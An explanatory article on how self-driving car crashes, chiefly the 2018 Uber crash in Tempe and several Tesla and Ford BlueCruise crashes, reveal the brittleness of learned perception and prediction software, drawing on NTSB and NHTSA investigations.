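# What self-driving car crashes show about machine brittleness, and how far the lesson applies to war

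## How a self-driving car works and what counts as brittleness

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which sensors and software do some or all of a driver's work. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had opened robotaxi services to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, and the Chinese company Baidu runs its own in Wuhan and elsewhere, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. Nobody fully controls the streets these cars use. Much of their software comes from machine learning, which means engineers trained it on recorded examples instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. Crash records can therefore show how a learned system performed in a situation its examples had not prepared it for.

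People who study AI in weapons also read these records, because armed forces rarely publish their own systems' failures. A weapon's performance is usually secret, and an enemy could exploit an account of its weaknesses. But a fatal crash on an American street can lead to a public report that lists the software's output, timed to a tenth of a second.

### Driver assistance, automated driving and operating limits

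Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road at all times. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, and in its finished form needs nobody to watch the road. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), distinguishes the two using the numbered levels of SAE International, an engineering standards body. In NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), driver assistance covers Levels 1 and 2, and automated driving systems cover Levels 3 to 5. A Level 3 system may still need a human to take over. At Level 4 the people inside are passengers in certain circumstances, and at Level 5 they would be passengers in all circumstances. NHTSA classifies a system by what it will do in its mature form, so a prototype counts as an automated driving system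 even with an employee at the wheel.

A self-driving system's operating limits, which engineers call its "operational design domain", are the circumstances in which it may drive. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one example in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber allowed its system to drive there at up to 45 mph, on mapped urban and rural roads but not highways, by day or night, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced only the limit to mapped roads, by not starting anywhere else. The person in the driver's seat had to keep to the weather limits.

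### The processing chain

The same NTSB report describes each step between the sensors and the brakes. The design is old, but it separates the steps more cleanly than newer designs do.

Cameras record colour and detail, which a car needs to read signs and traffic lights. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to each surface and produce a three-dimensional outline of the scene. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It measures speed well and works through rain, fog and dust that obscure a camera's view. Uber's car carried one lidar with a range of more than 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam, and eleven cameras. Companies disagree about which sensors are necessary. Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), argues that a driverless car needs all three kinds, while Tesla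 is trying to build one with cameras alone.

Software picks out objects in the combined sensor data (detection) and labels each one (classification). Uber's system had labels for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and used "other" for anything unknown. The software can fail to register a real obstacle (a missed detection) or register one that isn't there (a false detection). Setting a detector to respond to fainter evidence generally reduces missed detections but increases false ones.

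Tracking links the detections of one object from moment to moment, which yields its speed and heading. Path prediction estimates where the object will go next. Uber's software based this estimate on the object's track and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally get the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labeled "other" got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no explicit goal either, but the software could project a crossing from their measured speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

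Motion planning chooses the car's own path and speed. Uber's planner began with the mapped route and changed it whenever an object's predicted path crossed the car's. Control, the last step, turns the plan into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Each step uses the output of the one before, so an early mistake can affect later steps. A wrong label can lead the system to assign an object the wrong goal and then predict the wrong path for it, and the planner will keep the car at the same speed because the data it received show a clear road.

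### Learned parts and written rules

Mary Cummings, an engineer who has also used road crashes as evidence about weapons, describes how learned software and hand-written rules traditionally work together in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). An algorithm trained on tens of thousands of images labels an object, and the label triggers a rule that a programmer wrote. In her example, if the software recognises a tiger in the car's path, the rule is to stop. In designs of this kind, engineers usually trained the detection and classification software and wrote much of the prediction and planning by hand. The goals in Uber's system look like hand-written rules of this kind.

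Programmers once decided what the software should record about a nearby vehicle, such as its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. In newer systems, training determines much of this, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains. Tesla replaced its older code with an "end-to-end" design, in which a neural network turns raw sensor data into driving commands. Waymo kept some components separate. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network fuses the sensor data quickly, a slower vision-language model (a network trained on both images and text) interprets unusual scenes, and a third network predicts what other road users will do and plans the car's path. A separate layer of software checks each planned path and can block one that breaks traffic law or risks a collision.

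These designs are more similar than the label "end-to-end" suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in Understanding AI, points out that the term describes a way of training, in which corrections flow back through the whole network, and that a network with several parts can learn that way too, as Waymo's does. The remaining dispute is over designs with no separate parts and no independent check. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), a Waymo vice president says such systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Axios treats the question as open and adds that the standards Waymo promotes also favour Waymo because of its long head start.

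When the software works in separate steps, a crash investigator can look up which label it gave an object, and when. A single network that turns pixels into steering commands may not produce such a label.

### Edge cases, the long tail, distribution shift and brittleness

An edge case is a situation that the designers did not provide for or that the training data barely covers. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) surveyed the research in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* and found no agreed definition of the term and no numerical threshold for "rare". They settle on a practical test, under which an edge case is new or rare, needs specific design attention, and will come up often enough in a full-sized fleet to be a problem. Electric scooters were an edge case when they first appeared on city streets. Some engineers use the term only for a single condition at its extreme, such as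 exceptionally low visibility, and call a rare combination of ordinary conditions a "corner case". Many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

The long tail is the very large number of situation types, such as a sofa on the carriageway, that are each rare but together common. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for hard and unusual scenes, such as animals or furniture on the road, special vehicles and a falling scooter. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept some 30 per cent of those. That leaves 0.03 per cent of the driving, or roughly one mile in 3,000. A person might go months without meeting such a mile, but a fleet that covers a million miles a week would meet about 300 of them every week. The percentage depends heavily on the filters, which Waymo's own researchers designed,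 so it is better treated as an order of magnitude than as a measurement.

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training data and the inputs it receives in use. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) distinguishes two forms. In the first, a new kind of object appears in a scene that otherwise looks like the training data. In the second, the objects are all familiar but the whole image has changed, as when the weather or the light shifts. For a network trained on streets in dry daylight, fog on the same streets is an example of the second form.

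Cummings defines brittleness as an algorithm's inability to generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. It is dangerous because performance may drop sharply after a small change, often without warning from the system. Her examples include snow covering part of a lane marking, a branch across a traffic sign, and a motorcycle lying on its side after an accident. Such a change in the inputs is called distribution shift, and brittleness concerns how the system responds to it. A car that slows and pulls over in fog has met a distribution shift without being brittle.

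Cummings attributes the problem to vision algorithms' inability to reason as human drivers do. When part of a lane line is hidden, a driver infers where it must run, but an algorithm has only the pattern it learned. Engineers can respond by collecting more examples, but new conditions will keep arising. Cummings was writing in 2021, and the vision-language model in Waymo's cars is an attempt to supply some of that reasoning. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and the model can signal that the car should turn round or take another route. This is a real change in design, but Waymo gives no success rate with the example, so we can't tell how much less brittle the cars have become.

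### Unfamiliar situations and mishandled ones

Discussions of crashes often use "edge case" for three different things. The first is an input the system has never encountered, such as an electric scooter when scooters were new. The second is an unfamiliar combination of familiar elements. Rahmani and colleagues give the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and a sudden braking event. The third is a situation the designers foresaw but the car still handled badly, such as a stopped school bus. Every American driver learns to stop for one, yet Waymo cars illegally passed them, and NHTSA is investigating whether a software fix worked, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

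Only a never-seen input or an unfamiliar combination tests how a machine handles the unfamiliar. If it mishandles a foreseen situation, that suggests a different problem, perhaps a poor rule or a wrong decision based on correct information. Liu and colleagues stress that a car can correctly detect another vehicle cutting in and still respond unsafely.

They also cite a study in which more than 90 per cent of automated-vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand, and they argue from it that testers should examine ordinary competence as well as rare cases. That seems right, but rare cases still matter. Most crashes will happen in ordinary driving because nearly all driving is ordinary. If long-tail scenes made up 0.03 per cent of miles but 3 per cent of crashes, those miles would be about a hundred times as dangerous as the average. Many recorded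 crashes also involve another driver hitting the automated car. Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, excluding the one in Tempe, and in 33 of them another vehicle struck the Uber car, according to the NTSB.

### Where the evidence comes from

NTSB investigations are the most thorough. The board, an independent federal agency, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes. It cannot impose those changes, and it does not assign fault or legal liability. NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives a target of 12 to 24 months per case and a workload of about 60 accidents a year across rail, road, sea and pipelines. Companies can join the fact-finding as parties. In the Tempe case, Uber supplied the data and a playback of what the sensors had recorded, so outsiders could reconstruct the software's output, but only with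 the developer's help. A report can establish how one crash happened but not how often such crashes happen, and the board chooses which cases to investigate.

NHTSA looks for patterns across many vehicles, and it can require a manufacturer to carry out a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect with a free remedy. For robotaxis the remedy is usually new software. The agency's defects office has more than 90 staff and aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in eight months and the fuller engineering analysis in 18, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. The office also opens "recall queries", which examine whether an earlier recall solved the problem. A recall is good evidence that a fault was real and affected more than one car. However, it may not show which part of the software caused the fault, and the agency removes confidential business information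 from the files before publishing them.

Companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. IIHS, a safety research institute that US insurers fund, calls this the only national crash-reporting requirement for driving automation. The reports are broad and quick, but NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns readers against treating them as statistics:

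- Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drove, so the counts yield no crash rate.
- First reports may be incomplete, and a company must file them whether or not it has verified the facts.
- A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data learns of more crashes, and so may report more, than one that waits for customers to complain.
- Automated driving systems have a lower reporting threshold than driver assistance, which makes the two totals hard to compare.

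A company may also ask NHTSA to withhold three items: the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operating limits. These are among the most useful items on the form for studying brittleness. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, ran into this problem with federal records that list a Tesla system as engaged but are so heavily redacted that the public can learn little else from them.

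Company studies fill the largest gap, because the companies know their own mileage and hold the sensor logs. Waymo uses this data to report a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. But the companies also choose what to measure and release. Liu and colleagues find that developers disclose little about their test procedures and that there is no systematic testing programme run by outsiders. A federal programme is some way off. The Office of Management and Budget lists a performance assessment for automated driving systems as a planned rulemaking, which would begin by asking the public how to do the assessment.

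## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The crash is unusually well documented. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) draws on 48 documents about it from federal investigators, Uber and the press.

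The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was on the second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop, in the right-hand lane, and the software had been driving for about 19 minutes. The road was dry, and the streetlights were on. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. Herzberg walked from the median, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

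### What the software recorded

The NTSB built a timeline from Uber's data. These are the main entries:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
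| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

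Radar detected Herzberg first, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and she was 10 feet out from the median. The software tracked an object at her position from then until the impact, but never labelled it a pedestrian.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from a goal and the object's tracking history, the record of where the sensors had already found it. Whenever the object's label changed, the software stopped using that history. When predicting a path, it then treated a person who had already walked several feet across the road as a new object with no past movement.

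At 4.2 seconds, for example, the label changed from "other" to "vehicle". The object had no history under the new label, so the software predicted that it would stay still. By 3.9 seconds the software had a short history to use, and it also applied a vehicle's usual goal of continuing along its lane. Herzberg had just entered that lane and was walking across it, but the software predicted a path parallel to the car's rather than across it. Each time the label went back to "other", the software again predicted that the object would stay still, because "other" objects had no goal.

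The lost history was only part of the problem, because at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact the software had some history and still predicted that the object would follow its lane. If the label had stayed the same, even if it was wrong, the growing history might eventually have led the software to predict the right path. This is hard to determine because the NTSB does not explain how the software weighed the history against the goal.

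At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software again labeled the object "other", and the object was now partly in the car's lane. Because the software treated it as stationary, the planner chose a path around it to the right, the direction Herzberg was walking. Three tenths of a second later, that path was no longer possible.

The car slowed from 44.8 mph during the approach to 39 mph at impact, but mainly because its route included a right turn at the next junction. The system reported no sensor or software fault during the trip, so it failed without warning, as in Cummings's account of brittleness.

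### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds the software detected an emergency. Uber defined this as any situation where avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 g, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). The second figure limits jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes. Under that limit the brakes come on gradually, which is comfortable for passengers but delays hard braking.

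When the software detected an emergency, it began what Uber called "action suppression." It withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The concern was reasonable. In 25 of Uber's earlier incidents, another vehicle had rear-ended a test car, and needless hard braking makes such collisions more likely, though the records don't show how many of the 25 followed hard braking.

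The car alerted the operator only when that second ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes the car as alerting her and handing back control when the second began, but the NTSB's final report rules this out.

The software would then brake if it could prevent the collision within Uber's braking limits. If not, it would sound the alert and slow the car gradually, but would not brake to the limit just to make the impact less severe. The NTSB concluded that this part of the design increased the risk of testing on public roads.

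These rules worked badly together because suppression began only when the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. A second later the car would be some 19 metres closer, so the same braking could suffice only if the object had moved away or the software had found a path round it. In a real emergency the design depended almost entirely on the person in the driver's seat, as Uber told investigators. She looked up about one second before the impact.

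### How late the car could still have stopped

We can use the timeline to calculate when Uber's braking limits made it impossible to stop in time. The calculation below is illustrative and does not come from the NTSB. It assumes that the car is traveling at 44.8 mph, its speed 3.9 seconds before impact, and that braking starts from zero.

- A speed of 44.8 mph is 20.0 m/s. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s².
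- During those 1.4 seconds the car travels (20.0 × 1.4) − (5 × 1.4³ ÷ 6), or about 25.7 metres. Its speed falls by 5 × 1.4² ÷ 2 = 4.9 m/s, to 15.1 m/s.
- From 15.1 m/s, constant braking at 7 m/s² stops the car in 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16.3 metres.
- The total is about 42 metres.

At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact, about 32 metres more than it needed to stop within Uber's own braking limits. It would cover those 32 metres in 1.6 seconds, so the software could have begun braking as late as 2.3 seconds before impact and still stopped the car in time. Both predictions that put a bicycle safely outside the car's path came before then, at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds.

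At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer stop in time. It was travelling at 43.2 mph and needed about 40 metres to stop within the braking limits, but it had about 22. Under those limits, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to full strength, although the car was already slowing gently for its turn, which would have shortened the build-up to about the time remaining. If the software had started to brake at once, the car would have hit Herzberg at between 31 and 35 mph instead of 39.

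By the same arithmetic, the suppressed second and the slow build-up had already made the rule against braking to lessen an impact nearly irrelevant in Tempe. When the suppression ended, 0.2 seconds remained, and in that time the permitted braking would have taken roughly 0.2 mph off the car's speed. The rule was still a poor one, and it could have mattered a great deal in a different crash.

Uber's limits were also well below what the car could do. Tempe police found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that stretch of road. Braking at that rate from the first instant, a car travelling at 43.2 mph stops in about 21 metres, close to the distance that remained. Real brakes need a moment to take hold, so this doesn't show that the car would have stopped in time. But it may not have needed to stop, because according to police calculations that Macrae cites, Herzberg would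 have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace.

### The reconstructions by Volvo and Uber

The XC90 came from the factory with Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could respond to pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands.

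Volvo later simulated what its system would have done in 20 versions of the crash, with different walking speeds and crossing angles taken from the video. The system detected at 50 metres that the pedestrian was on a collision path, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

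Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency, so most of the difference in outcome must come from what each system did next. Volvo's braked hard immediately, while Uber's waited a second and then began to slow gently. The car therefore had two chances to avoid the crash. The software could have predicted Herzberg's path by about 2.3 seconds before impact and braked within its limits, or recognised her late and braked hard.

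Volvo was assessing its own product, and for its simulation it assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also travelling at or just above 43 mph, the top of the range in which Volvo's pedestrian braking could work. A physical test partly supports the simulation. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The NTSB reports that the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

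Uber ran a different reconstruction, processing the sensor data from the crash with its software from September 2018, six months after the crash. By then its engineers had changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the new version labelled Herzberg correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. Uber said this would have prevented the crash.

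This is a weak test of the new software, because Uber ran it on a single case that its engineers already knew. The version also included other changes, so the result can't show which of them made the difference. The result is much stronger evidence about the sensors, because if a later program could find the pedestrian in the same data 4.5 seconds before impact, the data contained enough information to find her.

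### Whether the car saw her

In the weeks after the crash, many people wrongly assumed that the car had not detected Herzberg at all. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018), a paper from that May, calls it shocking that Uber's systems were "unable to detect the pedestrian", and tests several object-recognition programs on the dashboard video that Uber had released. The video probably encouraged the mistake, because Herzberg appears in it only about two seconds before the impact and seems to come out of the dark. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than it appears in the video. A police officer at the wheel of the crash car could make out a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away.

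Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, lidar had detected her by 5.2 seconds, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. The system failed in the steps after detection, when it had to label her, predict her path and decide whether to brake.

Later accounts often blur the difference between detecting the pedestrian and labelling her correctly. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, a response to the board's preliminary findings, points out that radar and lidar detected her more than 100 metres away but still describes the crash as a failure of the perception system. That is fair if "perception" includes labelling. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes a description of the AI as failing by "not recognising the pedestrian". The system did fail to label her as a pedestrian, but it had detected her. Better sensors are the natural remedy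 when a car fails to detect someone, but they would have done little here because the car discarded what it had already measured.

IEEE Spectrum's narrower claim, that the software could label something a pedestrian only near a crosswalk, contradicts the NTSB report's description of the design, in which the software could label a pedestrian anywhere. One sentence in the report could give the impression that a crosswalk was required, since it links the software's failure to label the victim a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk.

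### An unfamiliar input or a missing rule

People often cite the crash as an example of a learned system failing on something new. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that the software repeatedly misclassified Herzberg. It concludes from Tempe and other crashes that automated vehicles need out-of-distribution detection (software that flags inputs unlike the training data) with a cautious fallback, as well as more tests on rare events.

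The record partly supports this reading. A person pushing a bicycle across a road at night combines the outlines of two familiar things, and the label kept changing, as one would expect from a classifier with no good match. But the NTSB does not describe Uber's training data, and it did not test the classifier on other people with bicycles. Its report therefore does not show whether Herzberg was unlike the training examples or the classifier was simply poor.

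Novelty alone would not explain the crash. Uber's software already had a label for unknown objects, "other", and applied it 5.2 seconds before impact and several times afterwards. But the software treated any object with that label as stationary. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would have given the planner much the same information as the label did. Of the survey's two remedies, the crash supports the cautious fallback far more than the detector.

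*Fast or Accurate?* (2022) attributes the crash to conflicting information from different sensors, which the car had no strategy for resolving in time to brake safely. The timeline only partly supports this, because every label after the first came from lidar, so the conflict was mostly between successive lidar labels. The timeline better supports the paper's broader point that a car should be able to take account of how uncertain its own information is. A label that changes several times in two seconds is a sign of uncertainty, and Uber's software had no rule for slowing down in response. The paper also cautions that this one crash won't generalise to all accidents with automated vehicles.

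Others blame the designers' rules. Fortune (2019) reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers". The software did have a gap, because it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Such crossings were common, and Uber had foreseen them. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added in a separate statement that over 70 per cent of pedestrian deaths happen between intersections.

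It is less clear how much that gap contributed. The NTSB lists it as one of three reasons for the wrong prediction, along with the wrong labels and the lost history. But the gap concerned the goals of pedestrians, and the software never labelled Herzberg as one. Instead, it applied the rules that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes and that unknown objects stay where they are, and it discarded her past movement whenever her label changed. None of these rules allowed for an object crossing the road. In the 5.6 seconds before impact, she walked roughly 30 feet in a nearly straight line. A program that ignored labels and extended her measured positions would probably have predicted her path into the car's lane in time for the car to brake.

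Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) cites the software's failure to account for jaywalkers and its loss of tracking history as signs that such malfunctions may be ordinary, understandable defects. That seems right for the prediction rules, since a competent engineer could read the rule about tracking history and see what was wrong with it. It doesn't clearly apply to the labels, because the investigation never explains why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle.

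In the crash, then, a learned component failed for unknown reasons, and written rules turned that failure into a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path. Its reputation as evidence that learned systems break down on unfamiliar inputs is stronger than it deserves. The crash is more useful for studying how the rest of a machine should handle an uncertain label.

### Uber's safety culture and the probable cause

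The NTSB put most of its emphasis elsewhere. It determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal cell phone visually distracted her throughout the trip. It then named three contributing factors at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, the division that ran the tests, and described all three as a consequence of the group's inadequate safety culture:

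- inadequate safety risk assessment procedures;
- ineffective oversight of vehicle operators;
- a lack of adequate mechanisms for addressing operators' automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

It also listed as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired (a blood test had found methamphetamine) and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

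That statement doesn't mention a software fault. The board reasoned that a system under development will have faults, and that their danger depends on the safeguards around the system. Uber had removed several safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's automatic braking without fully replacing it, and about five months before the crash it had gone from two employees in each car to one. Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable".

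Uber's self-driving division had few ways of noticing what it had given up. It employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations was also responsible for safety, but had no experience in safety management. IEEE Spectrum reports that staff were expected to follow Uber's general company values, including "We have a bias for action and accountability". According to Macrae, new software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, and employees who saw a danger had no power to halt testing.

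Macrae uses the crash to connect the organisation with the code. He calls the discarded history "hazard masking" because the design concealed a danger the sensors had picked up. He describes the sequence as a "failure cascade" in which the wrong label led to a wrong predicted path, which prevented early braking, and the suppression rule then prevented late braking. His account matches the timeline closely. His larger framework rests on this one crash and partly on press reports, and he calls it provisional. *What's my role?* (2024), which models who was responsible for what in Tempe, cites an earlier analysis that found pressure to deliver a working system and a preference for smooth normal performance over safety. Suppressing hard braking to avoid false alarms looks like an example of that preference. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable.

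The organisational explanation accounts for how a known kind of fault reached a public road with so few safeguards, but it doesn't explain the fault itself. The probable cause also has limited use for judging a car with no operator on board, because protecting pedestrians from a mistake then depends mostly on the software's steps from labelling an object to braking.

Uber's fixes are some evidence that the organisation was the deeper problem. Uber resumed public testing on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, because Uber had moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which braking command would take priority. Engineers had also removed the one-second suppression, raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking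 to lessen an impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though a car has more time to identify an object at 25 mph than at 45. Although faults are easier to find after a crash, none of these changes needed a new invention. People regularly crossed the road between junctions on the test route, and a formal review would have had a good chance of revealing that the software did not allow for this.

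## Obstacles that were not recognised, and obstacles that were not there

Uber's sensors detected Elaine Herzberg in time for the car to stop. In other crashes, the car detected the obstacle too late to matter, or left no record of detecting it. Most of the well-investigated cases involve driver assistance, where a human was supposed to be watching the road, so the machine's failure is only part of the cause. The Waymo and Cruise cases below involve automated driving systems.

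### Trucks crossing the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove into the side of a semi-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. The day was clear and the road was dry. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds. His last action was to set the cruise speed to 74 mph, less than two minutes before the crash. The car neither warned him nor braked.

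A camera detector with a fixed set of classes learns from labelled examples and responds to things that resemble them. Tesla's camera system used a Mobileye chip, which classified targets using a large set of images of vehicle rear ends. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that dataset. The radar was designed to detect vehicles travelling in the same direction as the car, but the trailer was crossing its path. Automatic braking also required the camera and the radar to agree, so a failure of either sensor was enough to prevent it.

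The NTSB found no record that the car had identified the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. This doesn't show which sensor failed, because the recovered camera images came from an unrelated event and the log might not have recorded a radar return that the software discarded. Tesla's first public explanation was that the trailer's white side had been hard to see against a bright sky. NHTSA's account of the training images doesn't depend on the light, since a detector built to recognise vehicles from behind could also have missed the trailer on a dull day.

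Crossing trucks are common, and engineers already knew that automatic braking handled crossing vehicles badly. An industry project had tested such crossings by 2011 and found that systems usually recognised the target very late or not at all. After the Williston crash, NHTSA drove a Tesla and a Mercedes towards a realistic dummy vehicle in a crossing path, and neither responded effectively. It also surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed its braking for crossing traffic. The agency found no defect, because the system had worked as designed. But Tesla's software let drivers use Autopilot on any type of road, including highways where trucks cross. The detector was unprepared for the truck only because its designers had built it for a narrower range of situations than drivers could use it in.

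Nearly three years later, on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit the side of a semi-truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and killed the Tesla's driver. *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reports that the driver had apparently not steered in the eight seconds before the crash. Tesla had by then replaced Mobileye's camera system with its own, so the weakness probably wasn't peculiar to Mobileye's images. But two crashes can't show how often Autopilot dealt with crossing trucks correctly.

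### Why radar ignores stopped cars

Radar measures how quickly the distance to an object is changing. A car travelling at 70 mph approaches a stopped vehicle at the same speed as it approaches every sign, bridge and guardrail ahead. Many car radars also measure height poorly, which makes it hard to tell a stopped car from an overpass behind it. Engineers have often dealt with this by discounting returns from anything that has never moved.

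Ford did so in BlueCruise, a driver assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators it wanted to avoid false alarms and needless sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph rule, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

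That report covers two crashes in early 2024, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stopped cars at night and killed three people. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane. In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota.

The Philadelphia car recorded enough data to show what happened in its last two seconds:

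- At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the software was tracking a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones.
- At 0.4 seconds it registered a stationary vehicle 49 feet ahead, which was the Hyundai. The camera had not identified a threat, so the NTSB thinks the detection came from radar.
- In the last 0.2 seconds the software requested a collision warning. It never requested emergency braking, which needed a higher level of confidence.

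Full braking from 0.4 seconds before impact would have cut the car's speed by only about 8 mph, so the confidence rule mattered little by then. The software's failure to register any stationary object in the preceding second and a half was more serious. Ford said it would not expect current camera-and-radar braking systems to detect a stationary car with enough confidence to respond when travelling at high speed in the dark.

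The NTSB put most of the blame on the drivers. One was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and the other was drunk and probably using a phone. It named the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia it instead cited the driver's speed and faulted Ford for permitting it. The difference makes sense because the rule against slowing for stationary vehicles would not have applied at Philadelphia's 45 mph limit, but would have applied in San Antonio even at the 70 mph limit.

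The Mach-E had done well in safety organisations' tests, including tests with a stopped car ahead. But those tests only went up to about 50 mph, so a good result was little evidence of how the car would perform at highway speeds.

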